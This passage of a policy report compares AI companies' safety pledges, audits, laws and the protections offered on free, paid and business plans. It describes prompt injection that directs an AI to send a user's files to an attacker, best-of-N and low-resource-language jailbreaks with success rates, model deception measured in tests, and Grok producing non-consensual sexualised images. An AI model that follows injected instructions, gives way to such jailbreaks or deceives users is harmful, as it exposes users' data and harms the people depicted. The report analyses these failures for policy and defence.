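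The limit makes sense for the dangers that most worried the White House, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A more capable model is more likely to provide such help, so it is reasonable to test the best one first. That reasoning fails for harms to ordinary users, because a weaker model may well give worse advice to someone in distress. The Seoul commitments have the same gap, since they cover only general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

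The 2023 promise to label AI-made content comes closest to a protection for everyone. Companies agreed to develop watermarks (signals hidden in the content) or records of where the content came from, and to apply them to audio and images from "any of their publicly available systems within scope", so a company could not keep the promise only for paying customers. However, the promise took effect only once a company had developed its labelling system, and it set no deadline for that. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien noted that the promise apparently left out text.

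At a summit in India in February 2026, AI companies made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which include testing models in more languages and contexts, according to PTI's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). The companies also agreed to gather evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* reports. Tests in more languages could expose safeguards that work well only in English, but the companies did not promise to fix the gaps they find.

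### Tests without a pass mark

Under the 2003 side airbag agreement, a car failed if the dummy's head injury score was above 779. The AI companies promised in 2023 to "red-team" their models, which means having people try to make them misbehave, but they did not define what result would count as failure. Ee and O'Brien noted that the pledge did not explain how the results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious problem, release the model anyway and still keep its promise.

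The Seoul commitments went further by requiring each company to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model crossed them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release the model at all. But each company chose its own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades the companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that their safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, and that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

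The companies have a partial defence, because a crash test measures a few well-understood injuries, whereas a general-purpose model can fail in ways nobody has thought of. The 2023 text acknowledged that safety testing was still an open area of research, and an early pass mark might have rewarded companies for passing a poor test.

That defence is weaker for specific protections. RAND Corporation researchers found inconsistencies in how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude responded to questions about suicide, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Meta pledge fixes, parental control after teen suicide*. If outsiders can run such a test, companies could agree on a score that every version of their chatbots must reach. Ryan McBain, who led the study, called for independent benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards.

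### Deadlines, counts and monitors

The Seoul commitments had one firm deadline, so outsiders could tell when a company missed it. Signatories had to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which gathered evidence until June 2026, found that Zhipu, a Chinese signatory now called Z.ai, still had not published one. It also urged Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full framework.

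The child-safety pledge comes closest to having a published count. Thorn (2024) announced that the companies had agreed to release progress updates. Eleven companies took part in the first annual report. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reports that companies had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removed hundreds of models built to create images of child abuse, and sent hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected abuse material to the American reporting centre.

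These figures show that companies are acting, but not how much of the problem they are catching. A company that blocks 300,000 requests may have missed 3,000 others or 3 million. The yearly counts for automatic braking, by contrast, gave the share of each company's vehicles that had it.

A few companies did report percentages. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's full report on the first year, records that Metaphysic and Mistral said they had checked 100% of their training datasets for abuse material. Anthropic said it was still setting up a system to match its training data against known abuse images, but that it had not released any model that produces images, video or audio. Five companies, including Google and Microsoft, relied at least partly on reports they had already published elsewhere, and Thorn did not audit any of the companies' claims.

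This pledge can benefit children anywhere, whether or not they use AI, and companies have little reason to charge extra for this protection. The main gap is in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Thorn found that almost no openly released models could reliably mark their output as AI-made. It asked companies to apply the same precautions to open models as to those they run themselves.

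The other pledges had weaker monitoring or none. The news agency AP noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that some commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The September 2026 accord partly addresses this. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the results.

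The accord also includes an internal team to keep the controls working and fix problems, according to *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) by China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻. The controls focus on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and on preventing models from breaking into computer systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", though it has no penalties, and suggested that about ten people would oversee it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, saw the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the approach positive in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

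Outside audits would improve on the 2023 pledge, but an auditor can confirm that a company's controls work without counting how many users they protect.

### Promises to teenagers

AI companies' most specific promises to users concern teenagers, and each company has made its own. In July 2026 OpenAI explained why it thinks teenagers should have access to AI, with safeguards such as break reminders and time limits that parents can set. Meta said it would notify parents if their child discussed self-harm with its chatbot, as OpenAI already did. Anthropic instead requires users to enter a birthday showing that they are adults, according to Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026).

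These protections reach only the teenagers a company can identify, and some also require a parent to link an account. Semafor points out that teenagers have little incentive to give their real age or link to a parent. If, for example, half of them gave their real age and a third of those linked to a parent, alerts to parents would cover one teenager in six, even though the company could truthfully say it offers alerts to every family.

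Software can estimate a user's age from their questions and flag the account for a further check. This doesn't depend on teenagers being honest, but it will miss some of them and wrongly flag some adults. A company that excludes teenagers also has to identify them. If a 15-year-old gets past an adults-only rule, safeguards that switch on only for known teenagers won't protect them.

### What the audits found

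Wang and colleagues produced the most detailed public check on the 2023 pledge. They turned its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the pledge's wording, and scored all 16 companies that had signed it. A company earned a point if its public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

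OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic had 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was about 52%. Wang and colleagues reported it as 52% in the summary of their first version, 54% in the summary of the published one and 53.3% in the results sections of both. The scores they list for individual companies average 52.5%.

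The companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score for this commitment is 17% in the summary but 22.9% in the results section. The higher figure cannot be right. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7%, so the average is at most 5 × 66.7% ÷ 16, or 20.8%.

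The results for single indicators show what companies were readiest to do:

| What the company's documents showed | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| It reports inappropriate uses | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
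| It tests for every risk named in the pledge | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team enough resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described what its models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since that information also helps sell the product. OpenAI had the highest score but did not earn the point for reporting its models' limitations.

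The scores measure public disclosure, so they can be too harsh or too generous. A company that protects its model weights well but keeps the details secret, perhaps for good reason, scores zero. Companies averaged 92% on labelling audio and images partly because half of them made no models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84%. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

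The scores also don't measure how many users have a protection. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers looked only at the company's flagship, so a company could earn full marks while most of its users had a smaller model with weaker safeguards.

The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed anything, because the researchers had none from before the pledge and none for companies that never signed. Comparing participants with non-participants was very informative in the case of Responsible Care. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledge better.

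An earlier and less systematic review, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, shows how little a company could do and still comply. Companies had promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, but the reward programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems, such as ways around a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, judged that most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, but often weakly.

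More recent audits cover more than the 2023 pledge. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. These are the overall grades and two of the six categories:

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
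| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The current harms category comes closest to what users experience, because it includes tests of how safely models behave and how companies treat private data. Meta had a better safety framework than Z.ai or Alibaba but did worse on current harms. A company's documents are therefore an unreliable guide to how well it protects people, although this category also covers military use and how companies handled past incidents.

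The index has its own bias. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose business users can add the controls they need. This is a fair point about businesses with engineers, but it does little for someone using an app whose developer added no controls.

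### When companies take a promise back

Carmakers did not abandon the braking pledge, but several AI companies have openly weakened theirs. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed its unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. This is the free-rider problem that Segerson and Miceli found in agreements with several firms. The argument is serious because a company that pauses alone gives up a great deal and may protect nobody. The braking pledge avoided the problem because companies selling nearly every new car in the country accepted the same deadline.

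Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and its promise to stop mattered because it did not depend on what they did. At least one rival will nearly always be willing to continue, so a promise to stop only if the others do may never take effect. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and that some companies had made them conditional on what competitors do. Its graders called this moving the goalposts and asked Anthropic to reverse its change.

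By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported the option of slowing down or pausing. According to the institute, each wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February change as one reason, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, so the two sets of critics overlap. The institute had given Anthropic its highest overall grade four months earlier. Both judgments can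 be right, since a company can weaken an important promise and still do more than its rivals.

All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but these did little to prevent the changes. Signatories promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. They also reserved the right to change how they met the commitments, provided they explained their reasons publicly. A company can therefore weaken its framework and argue that it has followed the agreed procedure.

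A pause would protect everyone equally, so dropping the promise to pause does not leave users of free plans worse off than those who pay. But it shows how much protection depends on a company's continued consent. Customers who bought a car with automatic brakes kept them whatever the carmaker decided later, while an AI company can change its safeguards for all its users at once.

### What the law requires

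New laws have made some of these promises compulsory, but the laws on the most powerful models mostly require documents, reports and audits. The chatbot laws come closer to setting a minimum for users:

| Law or code | Whom it covers | Main requirements | A minimum protection for users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | No |
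| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models that sign it | Documentation and a copyright policy; risk assessment for the most powerful models | No |
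| New York law on AI companions, from November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | Response to signs of suicidal thoughts, reminders that the user is talking to a machine | Yes |
| California SB 243, from January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Similar duties, plus extra protections for known minors | Yes |

The main weakness of the pledges was that nobody could compel a company to report anything, and the laws on frontier models address this. In New York, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

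SB 53 lets a large developer change its safety framework, even to lower its own standards, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause.

The Illinois law goes further by requiring outside audits. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, two months before the companies promised outside audits in the White House accord. Anthropic had already committed to them in its own framework. The accord may bring audits sooner or to more companies, but it doesn't deserve credit for the whole change. Similarly, many states already required seat belts when carmakers made them standard.

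The EU's code of practice is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, while one that refuses must show this another way. Thorn, which contributed to the code, reports that the code makes companies document how they remove child abuse material from their training data. The code's duties to assess and reduce severe risks apply only to the most powerful models, much like the White House and Seoul pledges. The AI Act itself requires companies to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. That duty applies whatever the user pays, but it does not make the system's answers any safer.

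The laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, are the closest equivalent to a vehicle safety standard. As enacted in 2025, New York's law requires every operator to have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243 requires a similar procedure. If the operator knows a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires measures against sexually explicit material and, at least every three hours, a reminder to take a break. Neither law lets a company reserve the basic protection for paying customers. But both cover only some products. SB 243, for example, excludes bots that only provide customer service.

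The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for the state's legislators, supports going beyond pledges. It found a lack of independent safety testing for commercial chatbots and concluded that voluntary commitments by social media companies had been largely ineffective. It also warned that legislators would be using untested policies while the evidence was still developing, a warning worth taking seriously given the record of early airbags.

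Even the chatbot laws in the table, which require operators to have a procedure for users in crisis, do not set how many of those users an operator must recognise. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but that figure will not include people whose distress the chatbot missed.

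## Which protections AI users get on free, paid and business plans

Paying for an AI chatbot usually gets users a stronger model but often not better privacy, which depends more on whether the account is personal or business. Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* lists OpenAI's most expensive personal plan at $200 a month and its Business plan at $20 a seat with annual billing. OpenAI may train its models on the personal subscriber's chats unless they opt out, but by default it doesn't train on the business's chats.

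A carmaker's more expensive version nearly always had at least the safety equipment of the cheaper one. AI plans are harder to rank by protection because their safeguards are split among the model, the product around it and the contract.

### Where the safeguards sit

Developers train a model to refuse some requests, such as one for help with making a weapon, and to handle others with care. This behavior is part of the model, so everyone who uses that model gets the protection, whatever they pay. To sell it as an extra, a company would have to train and maintain a second model with weaker safeguards for its cheaper plans. The company would gain little, because few people would pay for more refusals and some would pay for fewer.

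Product safeguards are software and settings separate from the model. They include age checks, parental controls, referrals to crisis services, account security, and filters that check questions and answers. A company can change them for one group of users without retraining the model. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology.

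Contractual safeguards are promises about whether a company trains on people's chats, how long it keeps them and who may inspect them. They are the easiest safeguards to vary by plan because a company can write different terms for each kind of customer. Most of the differences between plans are contractual.

Some safeguards apply whatever the customer has negotiated. Anthropic's filters check all traffic to its strongest models, even from businesses whose data it has agreed not to keep, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child abuse, even when it keeps nothing else, so that staff can review and report them. These safeguards mostly protect people other than the customer, so customers would have little reason to pay for them.

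### Personal accounts, free and paid

OpenAI and Anthropic set the same training default for free and paid personal accounts. Google's paid personal plans don't change its data terms either, according to aifamilynetwork, in *Free, Google One, or Workspace*, a newsletter for families. These were the terms in the second half of 2026, except that xAI's date from May 2025 and the source for Meta's is undated and probably older:

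| Company | Does it train on people's content? | How long it keeps chats | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Saved chats until the user deletes them; temporary chats for up to 30 days | Parental controls |
| Anthropic | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to 5 years in training data if the user allows training; deleted chats for up to 30 days | Adults only |
| Google | Yes, unless the user stops saving activity | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user stops saving activity | In March 2025, activity saving was off by default for under-18s |
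| Meta | Yes, on public posts, with no opt-out | Until the user deletes them with a command | Alerts to parents about self-harm |
| xAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Ages 13 to 17 need a parent's permission |

The entry for Meta comes from AARP, an American organisation for older people. It covers posts on Facebook and Instagram rather than chats with Meta's assistant, so it is only loosely comparable with the other entries.

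Opting out is free and gives a personal user roughly the protection that a business customer has by default, but the user has to know about the setting. Opting out also leaves gaps. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Google keeps chats that its human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them sooner. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns people not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

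People who used Grok, xAI's chatbot, without logging in had the least choice about whether their data was used for training. Some of those outside the European Union and Britain could not opt out, according to xAI (2025). ChatGPT users can opt out without logging in, but the choice applies only to the browser they are using.

A company can also reverse a default. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on personal chats only if users turned that setting on. It then switched to training on them unless users turn the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). It also extended retention from 30 days to five years for people who allow training. The default for business customers did not change.

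Controls for minors differ by company more than by price. Under its March 2025 terms, Google saved adults' activity by default but left saving off for under-18s unless they turned it on. This protected teenagers without requiring them or their parents to find a setting, provided Google knew their age. xAI relied more on parents. It allowed teenagers to use Grok with a parent's permission, warned that some features could produce sexual situations or violence, and told parents to choose suitable settings.

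### What business accounts add

A business account changes the starting point for training and gives an administrator more control:

| Company | Does it train on chats? | How long it keeps them | Extra controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not by default | Qualifying organisations can choose | Central login; the largest customers can hold their own encryption keys |
| Anthropic | Not by default | 30 days for developers, with exceptions; Enterprise customers can choose | Central login on Team and Enterprise; audit logs on Enterprise only |
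| Google | Not without permission | Up to 36 months in the Gemini app, as the administrator chooses | Audit logs and administrator settings |
| xAI | No | 30 days for developers, with exceptions; some can choose zero | Central login and audit tools on Enterprise |

"Developers" here means customers who connect a model to their own software through a programming interface (API). Grok Business costs $30 a seat, according to TestingCatalog's *ICYMI*. ICAI's *xAI Unveils Grok Business and Grok Enterprise* lists the audit tools as part of the larger plan, Grok Enterprise.

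Business accounts don't necessarily keep less data than personal ones. Google keeps chats for 18 months by default on both workplace and personal accounts, and keeps unsaved chats for up to 72 hours on both. But on workplace accounts, Google needs permission before it lets people review chats or trains on them, and an administrator decides when chats are deleted.

The privacy of a business plan is fairly cheap. An individual can buy a Google Workspace account for about $10 a month, according to aifamilynetwork. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a minimum of two users for ChatGPT Business, so the smallest account costs $40 a month at the $20 per user that Fritz AI reports. The top personal plan costs $200 a month and offers more usage and stronger models, but its default is no more protective.

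xAI has put an explicit price on the protection. It doesn't train on business customers' data, but in some cases it offers free credits to those who let it, according to SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs*, which uses the company's new name. A business can judge whether the credits are worth more than its privacy. Someone on a free personal plan makes a similar trade with less information, and may not notice that there is one.

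Plan pages list protections and conveniences side by side. They are easier to compare after asking who benefits:

| Feature | Who gets it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary or incognito chats | Free and paid personal users | Protection for the user's privacy |
| No training by default | Business customers | Protection for the user and the employer |
| Central login (single sign-on) | Business customers | Security for employers with many accounts |
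| Audit logs | Some business customers | Protection for the employer, with less privacy for employees |
| Higher limits and priority at busy times | People who pay more | Convenience |
| A stronger model | Mostly people who pay | Convenience, and protection if it makes fewer harmful mistakes |

Counting the features a free plan lacks would exaggerate how badly it protects its users. An individual loses little without single sign-on, which lets an employer control its staff's accounts from one place. Audit logs can help a bank discover that someone has stolen an employee's password, but they can also show the bank what that employee has been doing.

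The difference in retention can matter a great deal, however, because a court order can override a company's promise to delete data. In the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that, according to OpenAI, the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because the company had never kept their data.

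### A security setting that spread from business to personal accounts

Lockdown Mode, a security setting in ChatGPT, began as a protection for organisations. It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the AI reads. For example, the attacker might tell the AI to send private information from the user's files to the attacker's website.

Lockdown Mode makes the last step harder by limiting web browsing to stored copies of pages and disabling functions that could send information out, such as the agent that carries out tasks online. The AI may still read the hidden instruction and give a wrong answer because of it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* notes that the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

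OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced Lockdown Mode only for large organisations, schools, healthcare providers and teachers. In June 2026 OpenAI began extending it to free and paid personal accounts and to smaller businesses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

Lockdown Mode is still off by default. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this, since the mode removes useful functions and many people keep little in ChatGPT that an attacker would want. But people who have never heard of prompt injection are unlikely to look for the setting, even if their chats contain medical or financial records.

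### Private data and the detection of misuse

Under zero data retention, the AI company deletes a customer's prompts and the model's answers as soon as it has processed them. This protects the customer's confidential information, but it can leave other people less protected because it makes some kinds of misuse harder to detect.

One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

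1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

If a customer asks for the same thing 300 times, a filter that examines each request separately may flag none of them, but a system that keeps the requests for a few weeks can detect the repetition.

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping businesses' prompts to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days. Personal users saw no change because Anthropic already kept their chats. By default, Anthropic staff cannot read the business data. Approved reviewers can in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log records each access.

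Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed the benchmark's private questions. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention to eligible API customers. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's data log requirement in the headline *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

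Both companies then proposed ways to detect patterns without their staff reading the data. Anthropic's system lets customers store the records in their own cloud account and have their own employees investigate warnings. Anthropic temporarily let eligible customers use zero retention with its Fable models while it prepared this system. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that examines related requests and sends OpenAI only a limited signal about the kind of activity it finds.

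These designs are promising, but the DeepLearning.AI article points out that software must still unlock and read the data to scan it. At the time, neither company had explained in detail how this would work or published an independent audit. A customer could be sure that fewer people would see its data, but couldn't rule out that a company system would.

Large customers influenced the outcome. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes work with more than 100 organisations and conversations with a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, though customers who store their own records pay their cloud provider for storage. Personal users have no similar group to negotiate for them, which may explain more of the gap in protections than the price of a plan does.

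### Are the cheaper models less safe?

Free users mostly get smaller models. These were the models in the chat plans of OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026:

| Plan | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-5.6 Luna | Haiku and Sonnet |
| Main paid personal plan | GPT-5.6 Sol | Also Opus, and Fable for an extra charge |
| Top personal plans | Also GPT-6 Pro | Also Fable, within weekly limits |
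| Business plans | Also GPT-6 Pro | All of these, though Team customers need premium seats for Fable |

The OpenAI column is based on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and the other column is based on the plan table that Anthropic showed in late November. OpenAI's cheap Go plan also uses Luna. Administrators can restrict which models their staff use.

OpenAI has published tests of its free and paid models, Luna and Sol, on financial, medical and legal questions, where a mistake can do real harm. Answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

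For every 100 answers in which the old model made errors, Luna would make errors in 38 and Sol in 32. Free users, who get Luna, would see about 19% more faulty answers than Sol users. They can also press a button that gives Luna more time for harder questions. OpenAI's own test counted only factual errors, so it didn't measure how either model responds to someone in distress or to a dangerous request.

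A smaller model can be safer than a larger one by some measures. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, showed less misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, in the company's automated tests than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic called Haiku its safest model yet by that measure. The next month, it reported that its larger Opus 4.5 resisted prompt injection better than any other leading model in the test. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, so ranking models' safety by size would be unreliable.

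A small model can also need fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under less strict precautions than its larger models of the time because it judged Haiku less able to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Free users of such a model are no less safe without a filter for that danger, but they still need protections against self-harm and bad medical advice.

A user's language can affect their protection more than the price of their plan. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated GPT-4's answers back. Trying several of these languages produced harmful answers to 79% of the requests, compared with about 1% in English.

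That result concerns a model from 2023, and developers have since improved their safeguards. In 2025 a group of government AI safety institutes tested two other models in ten languages and found that protection outside English tended to be slightly weaker. The gap was much smaller than in the GPT-4 experiment, but the methods and models differed, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress.

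A paying customer who writes in a poorly covered language may therefore have weaker protection than a free user who writes in English. Upgrading might not help, because the company sells the same model in every language. The remedy is to train and test the model in more languages, which would benefit users on every plan that includes it.

### When paying removes someone else's protection

Some paid features weaken a protection for people who never chose the plan. The clearest example is the visible watermark, which shows viewers that AI made an image or video. This helps people avoid being deceived and makes it harder to pass off a fake picture of someone as real.

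In November 2025 Google put a visible watermark on images that free users and many paying users made with its Nano Banana Pro model. It removed the watermark for subscribers to Ultra, its most expensive personal plan, and in a tool for developers. Fritz AI's 2026 price comparison listed watermark-free video from OpenAI's Sora only on the $200 plan.

Google argued that professionals need a clean image, which is true of a designer preparing an advertisement. It also kept SynthID, an invisible signal that software can detect, in every image. This lets people check a suspicious picture if they think to do so and have access to the right tool, but it gives no warning to someone scrolling past.

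The visible mark is weak protection because free users can crop it out or paint over it, but it still labels images made by users who don't bother to remove it. Selling its removal takes the label off the work of people willing to spend the most on convincing images. A company could offer professionals unmarked files and still require a visible notice when they publish realistic pictures of people, though it would struggle to enforce this outside its own services.

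xAI used payment in the opposite way, as a restriction meant to reduce harm. In early January 2026, people on the social network X were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

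On 9 January, X users began receiving messages from Grok that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. X argued that this would help hold abusers accountable because subscribers have to give payment details. It probably also reduced the number of people who could make abusive images through Grok's public replies. But subscribers could still make them, and people who didn't pay could still edit images in the separate Grok app and on its website. The British prime minister's office objected that the change made creating unlawful images a premium service.

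The people who needed protection were the women and children in the photographs, whether or not the person who used Grok to undress them in those images had a subscription. On 14 January X announced a better-targeted measure, under which Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

Even the later rule worked only partly. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards found that it still often produced sexualised images of people, including when they told it that the person had not consented. The paywall had failed because it restricted who could make requests rather than what they could request. The later rule did restrict the requests themselves, but its protection depended on how reliably the software recognised a forbidden one.

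### What it costs to protect one more user

An AI company can give all its users a new safeguard within days. But a filter that checks every question costs money every time someone asks one, whereas a carmaker pays for an airbag once, when it builds the car.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are smaller models that check questions and answers against written rules about what is allowed, mainly to stop people getting help with dangerous weapons. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that an early version cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. That version needed 23.7% more computing and raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

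Anthropic's next version, described in January 2026, needed only about 1% more computing and refused about 0.05% of harmless requests. It limited the extra computing by running a lightweight check on everything and a more thorough one only on suspicious conversations.

Suppose a free user sends 300 messages a month and each message costs the company a fifth of a cent to answer, for a total of 60 cents. The early system would add about 14 cents to that total, and the later one about 0.6 cents. For 500 million users, the added cost would be $71 million a month with the early system and $3 million with the later one. A company might be tempted to leave free users out to save $71 million, but saving $3 million would be a weak excuse.

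The cost of safety checks also depends on the number of messages. In August 2026 OpenAI removed the limit on text chats for free users, so any check that runs on every message now has to run more often. Free users pay no subscription, although advertising can cover some of the cost. A carmaker that makes a feature standard, by contrast, can raise the price of the base version.

Software safeguards can spread much faster than car safety equipment, however. OpenAI planned to move its free users to Luna within a week, according to its *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. ESC will take decades to reach nearly every American car. If a safeguard runs on an AI company's own servers, nobody has to wait for old products to wear out, so a long delay between business and personal users is usually the company's decision.

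Some of those decisions follow from customers' legal duties. An American hospital that gives patient records to an AI company needs a contract that meets HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. Banks and law firms also have confidentiality duties. These customers need control over how long data is kept, a record of who saw what, and a promise that their clients' data won't be used to train a model. Most people chatting at home have no such duties, so a company can reasonably choose not to build audit systems for them.

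The same reason justifies some, but not all, differences between business plans. Anthropic offers its HIPAA-ready service on its Enterprise plan but not on the smaller Team plan, although a small clinic has the same kind of patient records as a large hospital. Google supports HIPAA in its Gemini app for organisations but not in Gemini in Chrome, so even a customer with the right contract has to check which product its staff are using.

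Legal duties are a weaker explanation for the training default. A person may tell a chatbot about the same illness that a hospital would have to keep confidential. Users can already opt out of training, so excluding their chats by default would need little new engineering. The companies would mainly lose data. Anthropic says in *Updates to our consumer terms* that this data supports safety improvements as well as better models, and Google gives a similar reason. If they are right, personal users are helping to make the models safer for business customers, who by default contribute no chats.

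## Vetted access to the strongest models, and models anyone can download

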